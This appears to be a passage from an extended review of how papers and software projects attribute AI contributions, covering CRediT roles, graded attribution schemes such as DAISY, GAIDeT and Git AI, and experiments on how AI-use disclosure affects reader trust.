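| Software | Claude wrote the programs | Doubtful |
| Investigation | Claude ran the experiments | Doubtful |
| Formal analysis | Claude drafted the analyses | Doubtful |
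| Supervision | The authors directed the project | Yes |
| Validation | The authors checked the results | Yes |

The authors could leave the four doubtful roles empty, but the statement would then credit nobody with designing, programming, running or analysing the computing experiment. If they entered their own names instead, readers would assume the authors could explain choices they had left to Claude.

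The second course could be defended on the grounds that Claude was an instrument, since researchers who use a microscope still get credit for "Investigation." CRediT leaves some room for this view, as Hosseini and colleagues list applying AI models to predict outcomes as an example task for "Formal analysis." But a person who applies a model in that sense usually decides what to predict and how to test the prediction, whereas Uddin and colleagues handed over decisions of that kind.

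*HIKMA* (2025) describes an experimental conference with AI-written papers. Its CRediT paragraph attributes the original drafts to a system called AI Scholar Frontier. The paragraph mentions supervision and validation but names no people, so a reader with a question couldn't learn from it whom to ask.

Other authors list themselves in the roles and disclose their use of AI elsewhere. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a study by two Microsoft employees, lists Juan Manuel Servera Bondroit under both "Formal analysis" and "Writing (original draft)", and separately discloses that Copilot assisted with log analysis, drafting and figures. The roles and the disclosure can both be accurate, since he may have done most of the work himself, but someone who saw only the roles would credit him with all of it.

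CRediT is least useful when a paper has one author. Contaldi (2026), a physicist, had an AI agent collect data on preprints, analyse them and write the first draft of a paper about them, and disclosed this in the first sentence of the abstract. A CRediT statement could only repeat Contaldi's name or leave roles blank. Such papers may be getting more common. Contaldi found that the number of solo-authored preprints had risen by 70% within a year in mathematics and in condensed matter physics. When a solo author uses an agent, readers would want to know which work the author did and which the AI did, but CRediT has no place to record this.

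### What "Validation" covers

Readers can't tell from the "Validation" role what kind of checking was done. NISO defines the role as verification of the reproducibility of results and other outputs, "whether as a part of the activity or separate", so it covers both an outside team that repeats an experiment and an author who looks over their own figures. The example tasks also include fact-checking and pilot tests.

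Dalton, Groothuizen and colleagues list nine people under "Validation" in their report on a pilot scheme for monitoring CRediT. Two of the nine are also listed under "Software", but the roles don't show whether they checked their own code, each other's, or something else.

Servera Bondroit's entry is more specific, because he added in brackets that his validation included a "human-calibration spot-check". The AI-use statement adds that the check of 90 rows was incomplete, that an AI helped sort the mismatches, that nobody inspected every row that passed, and that the check provides no independent evidence of reliability. A reader who read only the role would probably have trusted the check more than its author did.

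Even a perfect reproducibility check can miss a flaw in a result. Uddin and colleagues' method is deterministic once the program is fixed, so anyone who reran it should get the same scores, and this would count as validation. But Claude had seen the test results of earlier versions while designing later ones. On the 11 datasets that shaped the design, with the most training examples, the method scored 0.09 percentage points below its strongest rival. On six datasets kept out of the design, it scored 1.30 points below. The two sets contained different kinds of task, so prior exposure may not explain all of the wider gap. Still, rerunning the method on the first set would only have confirmed the smaller gap. Readers know about the problem because Uddin and colleagues reported it.

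An AI may also do the checking. For *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026), Claude wrote much of the analysis code and GPT-6 Astra made separate verification calls, but the authors had not yet judged some of the checks when they submitted the paper. *An exact certificate-based enumeration of Rolle words of degree six* (2026), a mathematics paper mostly produced by ChatGPT, warns that repeated checks within one AI-assisted workflow do not replace an independent audit. A person's name under "Validation" would not show that a second model helped verify the first paper or that the second paper lacked an independent audit.

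One sentence can be enough to avoid this if it states who did a check, with what tool, and on which parts of the paper. For example, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) states that T. Akiyama used OpenAI's Codex to recheck one equation and one table.

### Where to record the AI's part

That sentence comes from an AI-use statement, and the simplest policy is to leave such details there and keep AI out of CRediT. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the usual argument against AI authors to agents that do research on their own, and asks scientists to disclose what the agent did and take responsibility for it. Readers who look for a name under "Formal analysis" want somebody they can question. A separate statement also has room for more detail, and journals can require one without changing CRediT.

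The paper that Akiyama helped to check states that no AI system is an author, yet all 32 commits in its first author's related pull requests name Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. A more serious problem than this inconsistency is that authors can keep a free-text statement vague, as some did in the sample that Leysen and colleagues read. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short decision record as they work.

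The separate AI-use statement may also get lost. Crossref, which distributes information about published papers to other databases, planned to add CRediT roles to its records in 2026. A database could then list Servera Bondroit under "Formal analysis" without mentioning Copilot, because the statement isn't part of the role data. As CRediT spreads, readers will more often see the roles without the disclosure that qualifies them.

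Reporting AI use under each role would prevent this. Under "Software", Uddin and colleagues could state that Claude wrote the programs and name the author responsible for them, without leaving the role empty or claiming the programming themselves. Authors would also find it harder to be vague because they would have to list the AI's work under a particular role.

A role can still be too broad. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out that CRediT describes whole contributions, not sections or paragraphs. In Shen, Zhang and Wang's paper on code reviewers, "Formal analysis" would cover both the statistics that the authors reviewed and the categories that nobody checked. Some authors also couldn't give much detail. The Rolle paper's author no longer knew which version of ChatGPT had produced some parts, and declined to give percentages.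 And if nearly everyone uses AI to polish prose, marking "Writing – review & editing" as AI-assisted will soon tell readers very little.

A fifteenth role, "AI assistance", would be easier to fill in and would appear wherever the other roles do. Yang and colleagues recount a partial precedent, a 2019 proposal by Matarese and Shashok for new roles to credit technical support and non-author translation or editing. But CRediT's existing roles are kinds of work, and AI can assist with almost any of them. The new role would therefore share the co-author trailer's weakness, because a paper in which an AI only corrected punctuation would get the same entry as one in which it ran the study.

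An official version of either change is unlikely soon. Hosseini and colleagues, who help to run CRediT, write that the roles haven't changed since 2015. They accept the need for an update, but say that researchers want incompatible things, that too many roles would make the list harder to use across disciplines, and that the resources for a revision are currently unavailable. Publishers already collect "lead", "equal" and "supporting" outside the standard, and could collect AI use for each role in the same way without waiting for a revision.

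Those degrees are also the closest CRediT comes to recording extent. *The Contributor Role Taxonomy tool must serve to record extent of authorship* (2026), a letter in *Nature*, calls for the taxonomy to record extent properly. It responds to an article in which Allen and colleagues, who helped create CRediT, wanted to update and extend the types of contribution. The letter acknowledges that CRediT has made authorship more transparent.

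Labeling contributions "lead" or "supporting" would help show an AI's share of the work only if the AI were listed too. These labels rank people against one another, so an author who did 5% of an analysis and left the rest to an agent is still its lead if no colleague did more. An entry such as "Formal analysis: Claude (lead), Uddin (supporting)" would be more informative. Under NISO's rules, a role wouldn't make Claude an author, though many readers might assume it did. Percentages would look more exact, but there is no common unit for measuring an idea, an afternoon of checking and a thousand lines of code.

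The extent of a contribution also doesn't show whether anyone checked it. The guidance for mathematicians and engineers in *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) treats extent and checking separately because a human check doesn't change where an argument came from. A role entry could also separate them by having two parts, for example "Formal analysis: Claude Opus 5.5; A. Author recomputed the main table from the raw data". Authors would need the second part only for roles in which an AI did substantial work, and readers would notice a blank there more easily than a missing sentence in an acknowledgement.

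## Proposals for graded attribution

*Graded attribution* records the kind or degree of AI involvement instead of a yes or no. A CRediT role with one entry for the AI and another for the person who checked its work would be a small example. Researchers and programmers have proposed several fuller schemes since 2025. Some grade each stage of the work or each task within it, while others grade how much credit the AI deserves or how independently it worked.

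### Grading each stage of a proof

Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan designed their scheme, in *From Formulation to Articulation*, for papers in information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting data. They give each paper five separate levels:

| Stage | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation (F) | People supplied the exact problem | AI refined a broad question in a way that changed the direction of the research | AI found the question and explained why it mattered, given only a general field | – |
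| Solution (S) | Direct prompting with little follow-up | A sustained exchange between researchers and AI | AI worked in an automated loop with tools, tests or other agents | – |
| Analytical verification (A) | Nobody completely checked the essential reasoning | The authors or their collaborators checked all of it | An independent expert checked it | A proof assistant such as Lean checked it |
| Numerical certification (N) | The proof doesn't depend on computation | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations | An exact or rigorously bounded calculation | Someone repeated the calculation independently, or a formal proof includes it |
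| Exposition (T) | AI wrote the final text under light human direction | The authors revised an AI draft | People built or substantially reorganised the explanation | – |

Verification has two scales because many computer-assisted proofs have two parts. An argument shows that the theorem is true if certain calculations give the required results, and a program does the calculations. Correct calculations don't prove the theorem if the argument is wrong, so Tian and Narayanan judge a result by its weakest essential part.

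One of their cases is a result Papailiopoulos published in September 2026 about a channel that randomly drops bits. It gives the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, to within a hundredth of a bit. Papailiopoulos posed the question and steered the work, while AI agents developed the arguments, ran numerical checks, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the manuscript. Tian and Narayanan rate the result F-0, S-2, A-0, N-2 and T-0. The calculations are rigorous, but Papailiopoulos wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning.

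Tian's own paper on data storage is also rated N-2, but it is rated A-1 because Tian reports having verified the reasoning. An ordinary AI label would fit both papers, and a statement that mentioned only the exact calculations would make them look equally safe.

The scales fit less well outside mathematics. They can be tried on the November paper by Uddin and colleagues, in which Claude designed and tested a way of classifying texts:

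| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0 or F-1 | The authors set the goals, and Claude proposed the ideas to test |
| Solution | S-2 | Claude wrote and ran the programs as an agent |
| Analytical verification | Hard to apply | The main claims rest on experiments, not on a proof |
| Numerical certification | N-1 | Test scores are ordinary numerical evidence |
| Exposition | T-0 or T-1 | Claude drafted the analyses, so the level depends on how much the authors revised them |

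None of these levels would show that Claude had seen the test results of earlier versions while designing later ones. A scheme for experimental papers would need a scale for that, such as one recording whether anyone had repeated the tests on data the agent had never seen.

Authors also rarely disclose enough for others to rate their work on the scales. Tian and Narayanan rated 24 AI-assisted results from public descriptions. They couldn't assign a solution level to 11 of them or an analytical verification level to nine. In three of those nine cases, the authors had accepted responsibility for the paper without saying that they had checked the whole argument, which isn't enough for A-1. Tian and Narayanan could rate only three results on every scale without inferring any of the levels, and one of the three is Tian's own.

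All 24 results are F-0, so the formulation scale doesn't yet distinguish between them. The numbering may also confuse readers, because a 2 means more AI work for formulation but more human work for exposition.

### The case against percentages

Tian and Narayanan advise against splitting the work into percentages, because the answer depends on what one counts. Time, pages, proof steps and importance can all give different shares. Contributions also depend on one another, as when a person's reformulation of a problem makes an AI's lemma possible. (A lemma is a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one.)

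In an invented example, an author spends 99 hours on a proof and writes 19 pages but can't close one gap. An AI then supplies the missing lemma, which takes an hour and fills one page. The AI's share is 1% of the time and 5% of the pages. But if we measure each share by how much of the result would be lost without that contributor, the AI's share is 100%, because there would be no proof. The author's share is also 100%, so the shares add up to 200%.

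The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain in game theory, averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. Here, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second completes the proof, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 50%. The split would be the same if the lemma had taken the AI a second and the author's part had taken ten years. The AI's share can therefore be correctly given as 1%, 5%, 50% or 100%, depending on what is being measured.

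This is an argument against percentages given without stating what is measured, as Tian and Narayanan recognise. "Claude wrote 95% of the lines" has a clear meaning, and a maintainer might want to know it. Broad levels such as "mostly AI-generated" have the same problem, because they are rough percentages of something unspecified.

### Facets of a text

In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Geraldo Xexéo describes texts instead of research projects. An author can rate a whole document, a section or a single paragraph. The core version uses the first three facets below, and the extended version uses all six:

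| Facet | Lowest level | In between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | F0: no changes | Spelling, grammar, local style | F4: restructured throughout |
| Generation | G0: a person wrote it | Completion, simple prompt, detailed prompt, conversation | G5: a multi-step pipeline |
| Evaluation | E0: no review | Automated review, partial human review, full human review | E4: independent or multi-stage validation |
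| Intent | I0: none or unspecified | Correction, transformation, new text | I4: help with ideas and argument |
| Control | C0: fully human | Narrow AI use, guided interaction, mostly AI | C4: largely autonomous |
| Traceability | T0: no record | Informal notes, some prompts, full logs | T4: independently verifiable record |

Generation and control are separate because two authors can each produce a text in a long conversation with an AI, one deciding every point and the other accepting whatever the AI writes. Evaluation is separate from both because an entirely AI-written text can still be fully reviewed. Software can turn the codes into a written statement for journals that want one.

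Xexéo's rating of the article shows how hard the levels are to apply. Xexéo gives it T2 for traceability in one passage and T3 in another. Xexéo also rates its evaluation E3, which requires a person to review the entire text, but explains that the review covered the conceptual structure and the main claims. That sounds closer to E2, a review of selected parts or aspects. If the inventor of the scale can rate an article a level too high, other authors probably will too.

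### Forms that ask about tasks

Under GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, authors declare which tasks they delegated to AI. Its developers explain in *GAIDeT*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post, that a declaration combines the stage of the research with the role AI played in it. Authors can use a web form, the *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, to enter who delegated the tasks and which model they used, and to select the tasks from eight categories, such as methodology or data management. The form then generates the declaration.

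The form can also commit authors to a claim that isn't true of their work. In *AI Use Disclosure*, a version from the City University of New York's CUNY AI Lab, the instructions for selecting tasks include the sentence "All were performed under full human supervision." An author who had left some of the AI's work unchecked, as Shen and colleagues did with their review categories, could not complete that form truthfully. A declaration should ask about supervision, because it is one of the things readers most need to know and the answer varies between authors.

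DAISY is a similar form, but its designers also tested it. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, asked 31 academics to write an AI-use statement for one of their own papers, first without help and then with the form. DAISY lists six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and authors rate the AI's part in each as none, low, medium or high. They can add notes about what the AI did and how they reviewed it. The researchers then looked for six elements in the statements:

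| Element | Written without help | Generated by DAISY |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI use | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| Extent of AI use | 13% | 74% |
| Authors' responsibility | 16% | 81% |

The average statement went from including 1.9 of the six elements to including 4.4. Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed, because the form asks for these elements. Everyone also used DAISY second, after already thinking about their AI use once. Still, most statements leave out the extent of AI use, and most of these authors were willing to report it when asked.

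One author first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar. Using DAISY, the same author also disclosed that AI had helped draft or rewrite text in a few places and create or revise several figures and tables. A vague statement can therefore come from an author who simply didn't think of the other uses. In an earlier design session, a professor said it would never have occurred to her to declare AI help with language, and then remembered using AI to come up with titles.

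The six elements don't include verification, so a statement could get a full score without saying whether anyone had checked the AI's work, even though DAISY has a field for it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also didn't show the statements to readers, so they didn't test whether the extra detail helped anyone judge a paper better.

### Grading credit

IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit grew out of a study of how much credit people think an AI deserves. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who imagined writing a text at a large technology company with help from either an "AI system" or a "colleague". The workers rated how much authorship credit this partner should get for various contributions.

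The ratings depended on the type of contribution, its amount, and whether the partner had taken the initiative. Participants also consistently gave the AI less credit than they gave a colleague for the same contribution. One participant, quoted in IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, thought credit came down to "the effort that was put in by the human."

If people give an AI less credit than they give a colleague for identical work, a label based on credit will understate what the AI did. He et al. conclude that AI needs its own attribution framework. For readers who want to know where the work came from or how much of it the AI did, the framework should describe the work and let them judge the credit.

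The toolkit mostly does this. According to IBM Research, it asks how much work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. It then produces a statement in a long or short form, such as "AIA No AI 1.0" for work done without AI. The question about relative amounts has the difficulty Tian and Narayanan point out. The question about review is more useful, though a reviewer's name doesn't show what they checked.

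### Grading autonomy

Other schemes grade how independently an AI worked, as engineers grade self-driving cars. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses six levels. At level 0, the AI performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests. At level 2, it combines several scientific tasks, but people intervene repeatedly. At level 4, it runs a research programme within a broad area that people have chosen, and at level 5, it also identifies the important problems.

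*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Google DeepMind, February 2026) suggests classifying AI-assisted mathematics on two separate axes, one for its significance and one for the AI's degree of contribution, and leaves the details to mathematicians. Separate axes are useful because "solved autonomously" sounds impressive whatever the problem. Google DeepMind's model autonomously solved four open questions from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but a reader can't tell from the word "autonomously" whether those questions were central or had just received little attention.

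A single autonomy level for a whole project can also hide large differences between its tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model with the help of AI, core contributors rated each kind of task on a scale from L1 to L5. Experiments and deployment reached L4, where the AI plans and carries out work within goals set by people. The design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at L2, so an average of L3 would misdescribe both kinds of work.

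Work that AI systems do with high autonomy can still be reliable. Tian and Narayanan describe a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami about how much a single bit can reveal about noisy data. AI systems proved its main theorem under the pair's high-level direction, and they later linked to a version of the proof checked in Lean. The same paper extends the theorem to several bits. Mahdavifar and Beirami directed that investigation more closely, but the evidence for the extension is weaker because part of it is a conjecture supported only by numerical searches.

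*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability, meaning how often the system makes errors and how serious they are. Autonomy is still worth recording because readers can then see which decisions a person may be unable to explain.

### Levels and line counts in code

Hora and colleagues found a few software projects that already ask for a level of AI involvement. PicoClaw, an open-source AI assistant, requires contributors to choose one of three for each pull request:

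- **Fully AI-generated:** the AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** the AI produced a draft, and the contributor made significant changes.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and the AI made suggestions or wasn't involved.

These levels would distinguish between Storchaka's commits, which now carry the same co-author trailer. The turtle fix would be labeled fully AI-generated, while a change he reworked for days would probably be labeled mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. The lowest level covers both AI suggestions and no AI at all, so a reader still couldn't identify code written entirely by people.

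PicoClaw's highest level also combines how much AI contributed with whether the contributor checked the result. Its description says that the contributor reviewed the code, so someone who hadn't would have no level to choose. This makes sense as a rule, because PicoClaw doesn't want unreviewed code, but it makes the label a weaker record. Contributors who choose this level because it best describes how the code was written also claim to have reviewed it, whether or not they did.

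Kornia, a computer vision library, separates human-written code from "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" code. Its policy states that the boundary between the last two is fuzzy and that nobody will be punished for choosing the wrong one. SHAP, a tool for explaining the predictions of AI models, has Claude keep track of its own part as "autonomous", "assisted" or "advised", so the contributor doesn't have to remember it. The turtle fix shows that these levels are ambiguous too. Claude wrote the fix alone, which fits "autonomous", but Storchaka had asked for it, which fits "assisted".

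Git AI, an open-source extension to git, avoids such choices by recording the origin of individual lines. Coding agents report to it when they edit a file, and it links the lines they wrote to the tool and model. It stores this record in git notes, which are attached to a commit but separate from its message. A programmer can look up which lines of a file came from an AI, much as git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line. The record covers only agents that report their edits, so code that someone pastes in from a chatbot can still appear human-written.

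Even a perfect record of who wrote each line would be a poor measure of each contribution's importance. If an agent writes 499 lines of tests and a person writes the one line that fixes the bug, the AI's share of the lines is 99.8%. On the turtle fix, Git AI could credit Claude with all the code, but it would credit no lines to Lingl, who reported the crash, or to Wentworth, who suggested its cause. Tian and Narayanan make the same point about proofs, where a short lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, reviews earlier research that found people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

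Line counts also miss what an AI contributes before anyone writes the code. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) objects that tools for tracing edits infer contributions only after people have settled their goals. Suppose a programmer asks a model how a login page should work, and the model suggests keeping users logged in for 30 days. The programmer then types the line of code for that setting by hand. Git AI would label the line as human-written, although the decision with the greatest effect on security came from the model.

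Line records are most useful for finding a model's code later. If a model turns out to make a characteristic mistake, maintainers could use Git AI to find the lines it wrote, which they couldn't do with a trailer that covers the whole commit.

### Whether more detail helps readers

Detailed records let people answer more questions about who did what. *CreditMap* is a system that logs the steps of research by people and AI. In its developers' test of 250 such questions, full logs gave the right answer to 94%, CRediT roles to 18%, and a yes-or-no disclosure to none. But all the questions were about the history of the work, so a yes-or-no disclosure was bound to fail. *CreditMap* also reports that detailed logs made reviewers more trusting, but those reviewers were AI models.

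Disclosure may make human readers less trusting. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested this on short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. All participants first read four articles without a disclosure, then eight with a note at the top, which was one line for some participants and a paragraph for others. The paragraph listed the AI's tasks, said that a person had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants could also view an article's source. After each set of four articles, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

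| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 41% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed note significantly reduced trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. The overall fall in subscriptions was just short of statistical significance, but the fall was significant for articles largely written by AI, where only 22% of decisions were to subscribe. The one-line note did not significantly change trust or subscriptions.

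These results come from 34 people, 16 of whom saw the one-line notes and 18 the detailed ones. Prajod and colleagues had recruited 40 but excluded six who hadn't noticed or read a disclosure. The articles without a disclosure always came first, so some of the changes may reflect fatigue or familiarity with the task. In interviews, participants said they checked sources mainly because a topic interested them, so the extra checking isn't clear evidence of distrust.

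The detailed notes were longer than the one-line notes and also reported more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the one-line note said that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed note mentioned structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks. Some readers may have trusted the article less because the detailed note led them to believe that the AI had done more.

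That could also explain why detail had the opposite effect in Altay and Gilardi's experiment on headlines. Their participants took an unexplained AI label to mean that AI had written everything, and a definition giving the AI a smaller role removed the penalty. Detail may raise trust when readers have overestimated the AI's involvement and lower it when they have underestimated it. Either change could make their beliefs more accurate. A graded label should be judged mainly by whether it leads readers to trust better work more. Altay and Gilardi's unexplained label didn't do this, since it lowered ratings of true and false headlines about equally. Prajod and colleagues didn't test for it, because they didn't compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones.

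Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed note, even though it tended to lower trust. Eleven preferred one line, and eight of those wanted a way to open further details. A short note linked to a longer one would suit most participants, and could work equally well for a paper or a pull request.

### Burden and false precision

A form such as DAISY takes about five to ten minutes, which is little compared with writing a paper. Rating every paragraph on six facets would take much longer. A paper with 60 paragraphs would need 360 ratings, or an hour's work at ten seconds each. Authors required to do this will probably copy the same code from one paragraph to the next. Xexéo recognises the burden and offers the three-facet version for ordinary use.

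The simplest way to reduce the burden is to ask for detail only where it matters. Tian and Narayanan want authors to describe the main components developed with AI, not to attribute every step of a proof. Resnik and Hosseini, whose argument Xexéo recounts, would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. Authors still have to decide what is significant, and the experiments on readers and writers suggest they will count less AI use as significant than readers would.

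Software could also keep the record as the work goes on, which would save authors time and make them less reliant on memory. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (Ahmetoglu et al., 2025), people wrote texts and came up with ideas, partly with an AI. A week later they often misremembered which were theirs, especially if they had mixed their own work with the AI's. Someone who fills in a form months after starting a paper may therefore choose the wrong level without meaning to. But some academics in the DAISY design sessions worried that automatic logging would turn disclosure into surveillance.

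False precision is a more serious objection to schemes with many levels. Xexéo's six facets allow 18,750 combinations. A code such as F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T3 looks like a measurement, but Xexéo hasn't tested whether two people who know how a text was produced would give it the same code. Until someone tests this, a difference of one level shouldn't carry much weight.

Tian and Narayanan limit the problem by using fewer levels and marking where they are uncertain. They put an asterisk on inferred levels, use a dash where they can't decide, and label one result "A-1/A-2" because they don't know whether its expert checkers were independent. Any form for authors should also allow "unknown". Without that option, the Rolle words paper's author, who could no longer tell which version of ChatGPT had produced some parts, would have had to guess.

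### Statements that nobody can check

Most graded schemes rely on authors to tell the truth. A lecturer in the DAISY design sessions complained that "there is no proof in any sense", and GAIDeT's developers accept that it can't guarantee verification. Leiden Madtrics presents GAIDeT as a tool for honest researchers rather than a way to catch dishonest ones.

Detail nevertheless makes some lies riskier. Nobody can disprove "we used AI to assist with this paper", but if a paper says "T. Akiyama rechecked one equation and one table", an editor can ask Akiyama. Anyone with the files can also test some levels directly, by running Lean on a proof rated A-3 or repeating an exact calculation rated N-2, whereas A-1 depends entirely on the authors' word. A journal could therefore ask for evidence at the levels where it exists.

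Logs help show where content came from, but *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that they can't determine who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm, because this depends on the duties people have in that setting. A full log of the Deloitte report might have shown which tool invented the references, but no one needed a log to establish that Deloitte had to correct them.

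Authors may also understate AI use to avoid a penalty, since some AI reviewers marked papers down for reporting that an agent had done the research. A scale makes this easy because choosing "AI-assisted" over "AI-generated" can pass as a difference of opinion, whereas saying nothing breaks a disclosure rule outright. A professor in the DAISY sessions noted that "used to improve grammar" could mask much more substantial help.

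Authors who understate AI's role also harm honest authors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 100 AI-assisted papers and 12% of 100 AI-generated papers are seriously faulty. If 40 of the AI-generated papers are labeled AI-assisted, that label covers 140 papers, of which 5 + 4.8 = 9.8, or 7%, are faulty on average. Readers who learn this will trust all 140 less. Authors whose papers really are AI-assisted then have a reason to claim a lower level of AI involvement too, and the scale gradually loses its meaning.

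One remedy is to make hiding AI use riskier than disclosing it. Under the policy of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, maintainers do not penalize AI use but reject pull requests they suspect of undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to be open, though it could also punish people whose code merely looks AI-written. Future Campus' *Research integrity demands an AI taxonomy* predicts that stigma will fade once detailed declarations are standard. The lack of a detectable penalty at Microsoft is consistent with that prediction, but engineers there were used to working with AI themselves, not just to reading declarations about it.

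A better remedy might be for reviewers to give authors credit for a specific account of their checks, which is the part of the statement that readers most need. Authors who had used an agent and checked its work carefully would then gain something by saying so. At present, they can't describe those checks without also admitting that they used an agent.

### Hiding statements during review

Conferences could also require AI-use statements but hide them from reviewers. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggested this for disclosures of AI translation, and a conference could extend it to all AI use. Authors would describe their AI use in the submission form, only the organisers would see their answers during review, and accepted papers would appear with the full statement. Reviewers then couldn't mark a paper down because of its statement. Many conferences already hide authors' names for a similar reason.

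This would work best for uses that hardly affect whether the results are right, such as translation or editing. It would do more harm where the statement helps a reviewer decide what to examine. For example, a reviewer of Shen and colleagues' paper would want to know that nobody had checked how Claude sorted the reviews into categories, because one of the findings depends on those categories.

A conference could tell reviewers how the authors had verified the work without telling them who or what had produced it. Reviewers of that paper would learn that each author had checked 30 of the 90 code changes and that no person had checked the categories, but not whether an AI or a student had assigned the categories. Every author would have to report their checks, including those who hadn't used AI, because otherwise the presence of a report would reveal that AI had been used. This requirement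 would also benefit readers by showing them which parts of human work nobody had checked.

Alternatively, reviewers could rate a paper before seeing the statement and explain any later change. Among the AI reviewers Leysen and colleagues tested, the language models lowered their ratings less for the agent statement when they wrote a review first, which suggests the order might matter for people too. But nobody seems to have tried either arrangement with human reviewers, and some papers would reveal their AI use anyway because the agent is part of the method. The statement would also eventually become public, so authors who fear their colleagues' judgment more than the reviewers' would still be tempted to keep it vague.
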